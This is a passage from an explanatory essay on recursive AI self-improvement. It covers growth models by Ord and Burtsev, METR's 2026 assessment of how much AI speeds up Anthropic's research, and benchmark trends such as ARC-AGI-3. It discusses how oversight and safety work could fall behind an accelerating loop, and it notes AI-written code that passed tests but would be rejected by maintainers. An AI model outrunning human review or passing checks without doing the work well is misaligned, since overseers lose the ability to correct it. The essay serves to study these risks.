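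Growth is faster than exponential only in the second phase. For the last phase, Ord uses the logistic equation, which Sandberg also gave:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

A is ability, K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate when ability is far below the ceiling. Dividing the equation by A gives a percentage growth rate of k(1 − A/K). This rate is 99% of k when ability is at 1% of the ceiling, 50% of k at half the ceiling and 10% of k at 90% of the ceiling. If k corresponds to ninefold growth a year, ability takes about 13 months to rise from 1% of the ceiling to 10%, where the growth rate is still 90% of k.

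Ord's sequence is only one possibility. If each round added a fixed number of points instead of a fixed percentage, growth would be linear once the rounds stopped getting shorter. The loop might also run out of improvements before its rounds became short, and then machine-paced growth would never begin.

The human level could fall in any of these phases, and where it falls greatly affects how fast AI would pass it. In the worked example, if human ability is twice the starting level, AI reaches it after about three and a half years and takes nearly five more to reach ten times human ability. If human ability is 50 times the starting level, AI takes nine years to reach it, but the rounds are short by then, so AI reaches ten times human ability about 13 months later.

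### What could set the ceiling

Ord thinks self-improvement could stop long before perfect intelligence, though people who write about it sometimes assume it would stop only there. He lists six kinds of limit.

The highest ceiling is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game stacked against it, and it might fail to predict chaotic systems or other agents. A lower ceiling is the limit on what intelligence can achieve with given resources. The solar system has one of the galaxy's about 200 billion stars, and spreading to others would be slow. Neither ceiling is a reason to expect a plateau near human ability.

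The next limits come from the kind of technology in use. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best program that could run on the same chips. A new kind of chip or algorithm could raise these limits, so a plateau they cause might be temporary.

How likely such a pause is depends partly on what AI research requires. In a July 2026 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said that progress could be explosive if it mostly requires making small changes to existing systems and keeping whatever works. Current models may be able to do that, but they have not yet shown they can produce the rare creative ideas that have changed the field's direction. He concluded that self-improvement would probably not cause an intelligence explosion, but he still found one credible.

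The two remaining limits, in the training data and in the AI that starts the process, are the most likely to stop progress near human ability. Much practical knowledge, for example, is never written down. Ord told Wiblin that an AI that became superintelligent inside a data centre might resemble an exceptionally bright new graduate. It would be the best applicant for any entry-level job, but it would not yet know how to run a particular company or judge a difficult news story. He guessed that it might need six months to 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job. Many copies could pool their experience, but they would still have to wait for events to happen before learning from them.

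There is some evidence that the starting system can limit a loop. Zhang and colleagues describe Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a language model criticises its own answer and rewrites it. Its gains stop after a few rounds. A 2024 study found that models without outside feedback often failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made their answers worse. And when researchers trained each new model on text from the previous one, the models gradually lost the variety of the original human data, a process known as model collapse.

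These results show that repeating a loop doesn't guarantee improvement, but they come from fairly old models that had little or no new information to learn from. They are less informative about an AI that runs experiments, checks its answers by computer and trains its successor on the results.

### A loop that speeds up and then fades

Burtsev's model, published in September 2026, builds a ceiling and a delay into its equations. AI's current ability makes research more productive, but only after the time needed to turn an improvement into a working successor. Research also gets harder as ability approaches the ceiling.

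His reproduction number is χa/σ, and improvements compound only if it exceeds 1. Here a is the strength of the possible feedback, χ is the share of it that survives testing, training and release, and σ is the rate at which further research gets harder. Suppose an improvement could make later research 3% more productive, but half of that gain is lost because people can't review all the AI's work. If the improvement also makes the remaining research 1% harder, the number is 1.5. A company could therefore raise the number by reviewing the AI's work faster, even with the same AI.

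In Burtsev's model, the loop time limits how quickly a small lead can grow. In each loop, the lead grows by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number. If that number is 1.5 and a loop takes six months, the lead can grow by at most 50% in six months. More chips or staff can bring growth closer to that limit, but only a shorter loop or a higher reproduction number can raise the limit.

The next table shows the results of Burtsev's main scenarios, all with a six-month delay. He set the baseline so that AI without feedback would reach general human-like competence in 2050, 24 years after the start.

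| Feedback strength, a | Peak reproduction number | Years to human-like competence | Years from there to superhuman ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Feedback matters even when its effects die away, so the reproduction number passing 1 is a poor marker of when self-improvement starts to matter. In the second row, the number never comes near 1, yet superhuman ability arrives about 22 years sooner than without feedback. In the third row, the number exceeds 1 only briefly and falls back below it well before AI reaches human-like competence, but the second stage still shrinks from 72 years to about 12.

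AI passes human ability in every row of the table because Burtsev placed the ceiling well above it. The reproduction number always falls towards zero near the ceiling. He adds that a scientific breakthrough could raise the ceiling and start a new period of acceleration, so progress might come in several bursts, each followed by a plateau. He had no measurements of the feedback strength and chose values that would produce different kinds of growth, so the table can't show which row is most likely.

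Loop time is central to both models, but Burtsev keeps it at six months in these scenarios, whereas in Ord's account the acceleration comes from shortening it. If AI also shortened development cycles, Burtsev's faster scenarios could be faster still.

Burtsev's model also covers improvements that spread between companies. If each of two companies carries 70% of an improvement's effect into its own next round and 40% into the other's, neither could sustain acceleration alone. But if both start with an improvement of 100 units, each gets 110 in the next round, 70 from its own work and 40 from its rival's. In one of his scenarios, companies that share improvements freely go from human-like competence to superhuman ability in 2.8 years, while secretive companies take 6.1 years despite putting more effort into research. Measurements inside a single company could therefore miss a self-improvement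 loop that depends on exchanges between companies.

### What a measurement can show

A score can become infinite without intelligence becoming infinite. Engineers often measure reliability by how long a system runs between failures. A program that gets 90% of its tasks right fails on average once in 10 tasks. At 99% it fails once in 100, and at 99.9% once in 1,000. At 100%, the number of tasks between failures is infinite, although the program has only improved from very good to perfect at one kind of work.

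Ord points out that METR's measure, the length of task a model can complete half the time, has a similar weakness. An infinite result would mean the model was perfectly reliable at tasks of any length that resemble those in the test. It might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity, and another model might solve harder problems with far less computing power. An infinite result for computing efficiency would be equally hard to interpret, since more computation may not help solve some problems.

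Whether progress seems to accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it, as with chess ratings. The scale matters less for singular growth, in which ability goes to infinity at a certain date, because the logarithm of ability goes to infinity on the same date. Researchers looking for singular growth can therefore use either ability or its logarithm.

Even a perfect measure could not show in advance whether growth would become infinite, because both of Ord's conditions concern the whole future of the loop. In the worked example, the versions with and without the floor have the same history for 24 rounds, or more than nine years. The version without the floor becomes infinite less than ten months later, while the other never does. During those 24 rounds, an observer who recorded every gain without error could not tell the two apart without knowing why rounds take as long as they do.

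Rising growth rates don't settle the question either. If ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would grow faster than exponentially but would not become infinite at any finite date. Ord treats measured returns above the threshold as some evidence for singular growth and returns below it as some evidence against. He also thinks AI companies should perhaps have to report their loop times, especially for main training runs and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

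Li and colleagues asked how soon an observer could distinguish accelerating progress from steady exponential growth. Their idealized observer sees each improvement as it happens and knows both the starting pace and exactly how fast progress would speed up if it were accelerating. The observer's answer must be right at least 95% of the time. With no deployment delay and their example settings, this takes 130 improvements if each raises ability by 1%. Those improvements take about 6.6 months, leaving ten months before the infinite point. If each improvement doubles ability, nine are enough, but they take about 17 months and leave less than two months.

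Real observers have none of these advantages, so they would need longer. But they may have information that the model leaves out, such as a company's internal records. The result still suggests that frequent small improvements would give earlier warning than a few large breakthroughs.

Uncertainty about the returns ratio makes dates even harder to predict. Li and colleagues considered a 90% range for the ratio of about 0.7 to 2.1. Their model without delay always ends in an explosion when the ratio is above 1. Half of those cases took less than about 17 months, but 7% took more than ten years. These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts, but they show how much a date can depend on small differences in the ratio when it is close to 1.

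### Ten times as fast

Growth can be dangerous without accelerating. In Ord's example, a constant tenfold speed-up leaves the curve's shape and ceiling unchanged. But the software efficiency of training language models has recently tripled every year with humans doing the research, and at ten times that pace it would improve about 59,000-fold a year. A plateau that human researchers would have reached in 30 years would arrive in three.

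A constant speed-up would also widen the gap between competitors. A company six months behind the leader would be five years behind at the old pace of progress. Ord thinks this would make one developer more likely to end up far ahead of all the others. Safety research and public debate would have to keep up with AI development, and he expects self-improvement to speed up the sources of risk more than the work that reduces it. He suggests responses including limits on how much AI's abilities may rise in a month and compulsory pauses when they reach certain levels.

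A company could also slow the loop by moving some of its AI researchers to safety work. In Li and colleagues' model without a delay, moving a constant share of them postpones the point at which ability becomes infinite but doesn't remove it. To turn the explosion into steady exponential growth, the share would have to rise with ability, reaching 47% when AI is ten times as capable as at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times. Even that would not guarantee safety. In one of their examples, AI's ability grows only exponentially and nearly all the researchers end up working on oversight, but oversight still falls further behind because it is the harder problem.

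## How much AI speeds up AI research: the measurements of 2026

In his model, Burtsev had to assume a value for how strongly AI's help feeds back into AI research. By then, AI companies were publishing figures on how much of the work their own models did. In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic after eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. The figures vary from a speed-up of about 15% to a twelvefold speed-up, largely because they measure different things.

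### From lines of code to the pace of progress

Suppose an engineer who used to write 100 lines of code a day now produces 800 with AI. By Amdahl's law, the whole job speeds up by less than eight times, because the other parts of it take as long as before. The engineer's company may gain even less, because its experiments still take as long to run and its next model still needs months of training. So the amount of code, the number of finished tasks, one person's output and the pace at which a company's models improve can rise by very different factors.

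Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day into the company's shared programs as they did before AI. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must then have made individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. The estimated gain depends on how much code matters to research. In a formula that gives code a weight of one third, eight times as much code doubles a researcher's output, while a weight of one fifth raises it by only about half.

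Counting finished tasks is also flawed, because a task can pass an automatic check and still be badly done. METR found that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes it examined that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark.

People can also work faster without producing proportionally more value. AI may do a chore ten times as fast, but the worker might otherwise have skipped it because it was hardly worth doing. METR (2026) therefore asked technical workers about speed and value separately. METR's *Featured Research* reports that the 349 respondents gave a median increase in value of 1.4 to 2 times, but adds that there are reasons to doubt the size of the effect. People find it hard to answer complicated numerical questions about their own work.

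The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the human work that goes into better algorithms, which also depend on computing power for experiments. Better algorithms produce perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

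### Figures from the companies

Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. That share doesn't measure how much faster the work went. An 80% share could mean that people write as much code as before and total output is five times as high, or that total output hasn't changed and people write a fifth of what they used to, which leaves them more time for other work.

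In September, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Even if AI did that 26% instantly, research and development as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast, so a larger speed-up would require AI to help people with the other 74%.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI used the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. People had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

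All these figures come from companies measuring themselves. In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed one such assessment, the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's case. METR thought a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

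### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's list of what it could see, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, included test scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, staff numbers, internal surveys, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews with important staff. Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data. METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

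The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends partly on unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that one could still argue from the released models alone that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

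A single jump and a faster pace can look the same for a while. If an index that normally gains 10 points a year jumps by an extra 9, it ends the year 19 points higher, just as it would at 1.9 times the old pace. A year later, it would be 29 points above the start after a single jump, or 38 at the faster pace. Scores from several models after the jump help to distinguish the two, and some of those scores came from the unreleased models. The unreleased models are also why METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic gave when it released Haiku 5.5, a smaller model.

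Overall, METR thinks Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the index's confidence interval because it also allows for doubts about what the index measures, which more test scores would not remove. Members of METR's team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

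The finding was surprising because METR reasoned that, given diminishing returns, a large acceleration would need an unusual increase in some input. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's use of computing power was still growing each year, but no faster than before.

Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. METR concluded that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Researchers at Anthropic described early signs that it might do so soon. The loop still needs people, so it does not meet Anthropic's strict definition of recursive self-improvement. But the pace had roughly doubled long before full automation, which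 shows that the possibility METR raised in May was real.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of several bottlenecks had changed more than once as it received more detailed information. The finding also concerns a company whose supply of chips is growing, so it can't show whether progress would keep accelerating with a fixed supply.

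### Reasons to doubt the figure

METR lists several ways it could have overstated the acceleration. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so messier work may have improved less. Causes other than AI may have mattered more than METR thought. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If a typical pace would have been 12 points a year instead of 10, a rise of 19 points would be a speed-up by a factor of only 1.6.

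It could also have understated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and automating more research tasks could increase the speed. The index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

The choice of benchmarks matters too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index differed from Epoch's because it contains more coding and more tasks that require a model to act over many steps, while progress in mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that, in most generations, Claude models had done better at software engineering than their general scores would suggest. A constant advantage of this kind would raise every score without changing the growth rate, so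 the choice of tasks would exaggerate the acceleration only if coding had recently sped up more than other abilities. Todd would still watch Anthropic's index most closely, since coding skill matters more for starting a feedback loop.

Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, which is its largest weakness. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. It removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, but it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

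Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster (statement in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report of Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

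Readers can still see the argument that scores have risen faster, but the redactions leave them much less information about why this happened and whether anything will soon stop it. Those two questions matter more for whether the loop will level off.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the public part of METR's reasoning. A burst of hiring, a new store of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none explains why it has lasted so long.

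METR thinks such causes did play a large part in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a similar, earlier statement by Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it had interviewed the people responsible for the crucial advances and confirmed that they made them without much help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly. If that account is right, AI did not start the acceleration, although it may now be sustaining it.

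The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, the increase is 0.9. If the contributions simply add, AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or 0.72, and other causes account for 0.18. AI alone would then have raised the pace from 1 to 1.72.

| Pace compared with before | Old pace plus AI's part | Old pace plus other causes |
|---|---|---|
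| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.06 |
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.18 |
| 2.8 | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 1.40 |

Other readings give slightly lower figures. If the causes multiply each other's effects, and AI accounts for 80% of the rise on a logarithmic scale, its factor is about 1.67. Another method compares Anthropic's pace of 1.9 with the 1.18 it would have without AI, which means AI makes it about 1.6 times as fast. All of these calculations are also approximate because the 1.9 covers the whole year since October 2025, while the 80% describes the end of that year, when AI's share was probably higher than at the start.

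*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why AI has to make a company's researchers far more than twice as productive to double the company's progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material.

First, progress comes mainly from better algorithms and more computing power for training, and computing power is growing no faster than before. If algorithms used to supply 60% of progress, they have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Second, researchers need computing power for experiments to find better algorithms. If labour and this computing power matter equally, and only labour increases, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the square root of labour. Making them improve 2.7 times as fast then takes about seven times as much labour.

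| Increase in research labour | Pace of algorithmic progress | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 2 | 1.6 |
| 7.1 times | 2.7 | 2 |
| 12 times | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Cotra's own range for this step is four to nine times. She adds that faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the company needs more labour to keep the same pace. Her rough estimate for October 2026 is ten times. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside. That is much better than having nine extra colleagues, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

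In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had said a few months earlier about Claude Mythos 5. Cotra finds that the polls agree surprisingly well with her estimate. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because individual gains do not produce an equal gain for the whole company.

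The agreement also depends on the weight given to labour. Ho and Whitfill estimated that labour counts for only about a third of research effort. If so, and if algorithms still supply 60% of progress, doubling the overall pace would take about 19 times as much labour, and a twelvefold increase in labour would multiply the pace by about 1.8. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate but do little to confirm it.

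### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Whether the pace has doubled matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it plans to manage dangerous abilities, contains a threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to reach it. One is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic thinks its models are not close to that. The other concerns the pace of progress and has several conditions:

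1. Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would see in two at the baseline pace.
2. The pace is double both the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without much help from AI and the pace it would expect without such help.
3. Automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
4. If the trend continues, it will probably bring even greater acceleration.

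The third condition requires AI to produce a substantial part of the doubling, not all of it, and 80% is clearly substantial. So the total speedup over the fastest sustained pace without AI should be compared with the threshold of 2, rather than AI's part alone, which is 1.72. METR puts the total at 1.9 on the index and at about 2 overall.

The share of the speedup attributed to AI matters more when the baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect without AI. If that pace includes the other recent causes, then on the additive reading it is 1.18 times the old pace, and the ratio is only about 1.6. With AI still supplying 80% of the extra, total progress would have to reach about 2.7 times its old pace to be double what Anthropic could have managed without AI. If the expected pace is instead the old trend, the ratio is 1.9 again, so people who accept the same measurements could still reach different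 answers.

They did disagree, although not always about the same date or the same condition:

| Date in 2026 | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report, on models up to 15 July | acceleration by less than a factor of 2 |
| 2 November | Anthropic's share prospectus | it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR, on the same models as the risk report | plausibly crossed by 15 July |
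| 6 November | Cotra, on METR's later findings | probably crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on Claude Mythos 5.2 | this model has not met it, though that is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic's amended prospectus | met, because of what it expects from future models |

METR compared the public risk report with a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

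Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish a factor of 1.97 from a factor of 2. The confidence interval for the index in October ran from 1.5 to 2.8. An estimate that uncertain can show that a company is close to a doubling, but not whether it is above or below 2. A threshold at exactly 2 therefore leaves much to the judgement of whoever applies it.

Anthropic's determination of 10 November avoids part of this problem by relying on expectations. Zinner sees good reason for the policy to allow this, because benchmarks show a faster pace only after the research behind it has finished, so a company that waited for them would act late. In its prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares, Anthropic first warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred.

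But a determination that rests on forecasts is hard for outsiders to assess. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR's public report leaves out the company's forecasts for future models, among other material. The determination shows that Anthropic expects to go at least twice as fast as it would at the baseline, but adds little independent evidence that this will happen.

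### A faster pace and a self-sustaining loop

A single doubling of the pace of research does not mean the pace will keep rising. When METR presented the model by Cunningham and colleagues in July, it asked separately how far AI might accelerate research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. Their standard for self-sustaining acceleration assumes that human labour and computing power stay fixed. METR's study of Anthropic could not test it because both were growing.

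Adding outside help to the toy calculation shows why that matters. Suppose that in each round, growing numbers of staff and chips add 10 points to ability, and AI adds q times the previous round's gain.

| q | Gain in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 12 | 12.4 | 12.5 | levels off at 12.5 a round |
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 19.4 | levels off at 20 a round |
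| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | keeps rising steadily |
| 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 74.4 | keeps rising faster |

With q = 0.5, the loop nearly doubles the pace and then holds it there. It amplifies outside progress but can't replace it, so if the outside contribution stopped, the gains would halve every round and soon fade. With q = 1.2, the pace passes double in the second round and keeps climbing. Someone who measured only a doubled pace could not tell which loop was running.

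The same example can be used to roughly compare METR's findings with Naam's. In September, Naam argued that the self-improvement loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. His reasons include that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that ideas get harder to find. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data then available. He still expects AI to improve very quickly compared with almost any other technology, and he acknowledges that he may be underestimating it, as many forecasters have.

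On a scale where a loop sustains itself at q = 1, Naam's estimate corresponds to a q between 0.1 and 0.2, which could raise the pace of AI research by at most 11% to 25%. METR's central figures imply that AI's contribution has raised the pace by 72%, which in this calculation requires a q of at least 0.42. The loop would then need to be at most 2.4 times stronger to sustain itself, and less than that if the pace is still rising towards a higher level.

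This comparison is crude, because Naam's measure of strength may not match q exactly and the example assumes that AI's help is always proportional to the last gain. METR's central estimate counts against Naam's figure, but its lowest plausible estimate does not. If that lowest estimate is right, Anthropic's pace has risen only 1.3-fold and AI's part has raised it by 24%, which fits a q of just under 0.2.

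Another objection to Naam's figure is that he estimated it from past data, when AI helped mostly with code. The loop should get stronger as AI takes over more of the work, unless the remaining tasks prove much harder to automate. Naam also relied partly on data from OpenAI, and the loop's strength could differ between companies. And he wrote before METR published scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, which made the acceleration much easier to see. Those scores weaken his claim that there was no sign of acceleration more than his claim that the loop can't yet sustain itself.

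Several of METR's findings are what Naam would expect. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and AI still makes no major contribution on its own to the most important parts of training. Naam also argues that better AI may be needed just to maintain the present pace of progress. Cotra, who is far more worried about an explosion, similarly says that AI's help must keep growing to sustain a doubled pace. She expects that help to grow, and perhaps to compound very quickly, because more capable models would speed up the researchers who build the next ones. Naam expects the growing difficulty of research to absorb most of the gain.

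Another year of measurements could help decide between them. If Anthropic's staff and computing power kept growing at their usual rates and its pace stayed at about twice what it used to be, AI would be amplifying progress without making it accelerate further. If the pace rose to three or four times the old one under the same conditions, Naam's estimate would be very hard to defend. To test directly what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing, a company would have to hold computing power fixed for part of its research and see whether better AI still made the work go faster.

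## Warnings and reactions in 2026

Two older claims about self-improving AI were that it could appear without a visible incremental path and that people would have no time to react once AI's ability began to rise quickly. The events of 2026 test these claims only partly, because no takeoff has happened. But the year's results show how visible AI's progress has been so far, and two security incidents show how quickly one company noticed a problem and responded.

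### A steady index and a sudden score

The record score on Epoch AI's capability index (ECI) has risen fairly smoothly. Epoch found that it had gone up by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability had been gaining about 6 points a year. Between January 2025 and June 2026, eleven models from three companies set new records, none by more than 3.2 points.

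Results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark are very different. Its puzzle games are played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize tested it with the Standard harness, simple software that it uses in the same way for every company's models.

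| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.0 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 158.7 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 161.1 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 167 | 62.7% |

Astra's index score was close to what the trend predicted. Extending Epoch's trend line to Astra's release date gives 165.3, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra was also not far ahead of its competitors on another index that combines many tests, where it scored level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and six points above GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

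Steady progress can produce a sudden jump in a test score because one test covers only a narrow range of difficulty. Suppose a model's chance of solving a puzzle is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the model's ability minus the puzzle's difficulty. If d starts at −5 and rises by one every month, the score goes from 0.7% to 12% in the first three months and from 12% to 73% in the next three. An index built from many tests smooths this out because, at any time, some tests are still too hard, some are nearly solved, and only a few are in the range where scores rise quickly.

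ARC-AGI-3's scoring makes the steep part of the curve steeper. It divides the number of moves a person needs by the number an AI needs, then squares the result. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that an AI that needs twice as many moves as a person gets 25% of the credit. By the same rule, one that needs four times as many gets about 6%, and one that needs 1.25 times as many gets 64%. A model could therefore go from about 6% to 64% by wasting fewer moves, without finishing any more levels. Later levels also count for more, according to *Schema* (2026), and a model reaches them only by finishing the earlier ones.

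ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after it could solve the games. It called Astra a "step-function change" but did not claim that the model had general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals that the real world often lacks.

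The software around a model, called a harness, also affects its score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ARC Prize's harness threw away the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves once the record got long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher number, but ARC Prize later saw a similar effect itself. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's memory features. Many reports compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

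A low score can hide ability a model already has. Someone who saw GPT-5.5 score 0.4% in the spring might have concluded that AI was years from learning an unfamiliar game. A high score can also mislead. The ARC Prize Foundation believes leading models had trained on many puzzles resembling its two earlier benchmarks, whether or not their developers intended it. One of Google's models used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code.

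The record up to September fits Christiano's prediction that a slightly worse system would come before a very powerful one. Even on ARC-AGI-3, models scored 7.8% and 30.2% before one scored 62.7%, although all three appeared within eight weeks. But danger may depend more on one ability than on an average of many. If the ability to run AI research without people improves as quickly as ARC-AGI-3 scores did, a steadily rising index of many abilities would give little warning of it.

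The index also shows the effect of something like a missing insight. The first reasoning models scored about four points above the old trend, or roughly eight months of progress at the old pace, and the growth rate then more than doubled. Over the next two years, several companies made small, visible advances. The case therefore supports the claim that a single insight can greatly affect the whole field, but not the claim that rivals can't catch up with whoever discovers it.

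### What outsiders can't see

Epoch's index covers publicly known models, so a better model that a company uses internally doesn't affect the index until the company releases it. Suppose a company always waits six months before releasing a model, and its progress speeds up from 14 points a year to 28. For the next six months, its public models keep improving at the old pace, while the gap between its best internal and public models grows from 7 points to 14. METR needed the scores of unreleased models to show that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

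*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 people from AI companies, universities and other organisations. According to its summary, 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly keep for themselves the AI systems that are best at coding and research. In a narrower count of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government.

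The most common reason interviewees gave for secrecy was competition, since a company that sells an automated researcher also sells it to its rivals. Ten interviewees mentioned the shortage of computing power. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case renting that computing to customers would be a waste. But ten interviewees pointed out that companies need revenue and have to impress investors. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have kept selling strong models, so the financial pressure is real, but a company can sell one model while using a better one itself.

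Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about how it would happen. Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought that steady improvement of existing methods would be enough, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out experiments and choosing which ones are worth doing, and many of them expected the choice to be harder to automate. Sixteen expressed some doubt about explosive growth on technical grounds, but only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement.

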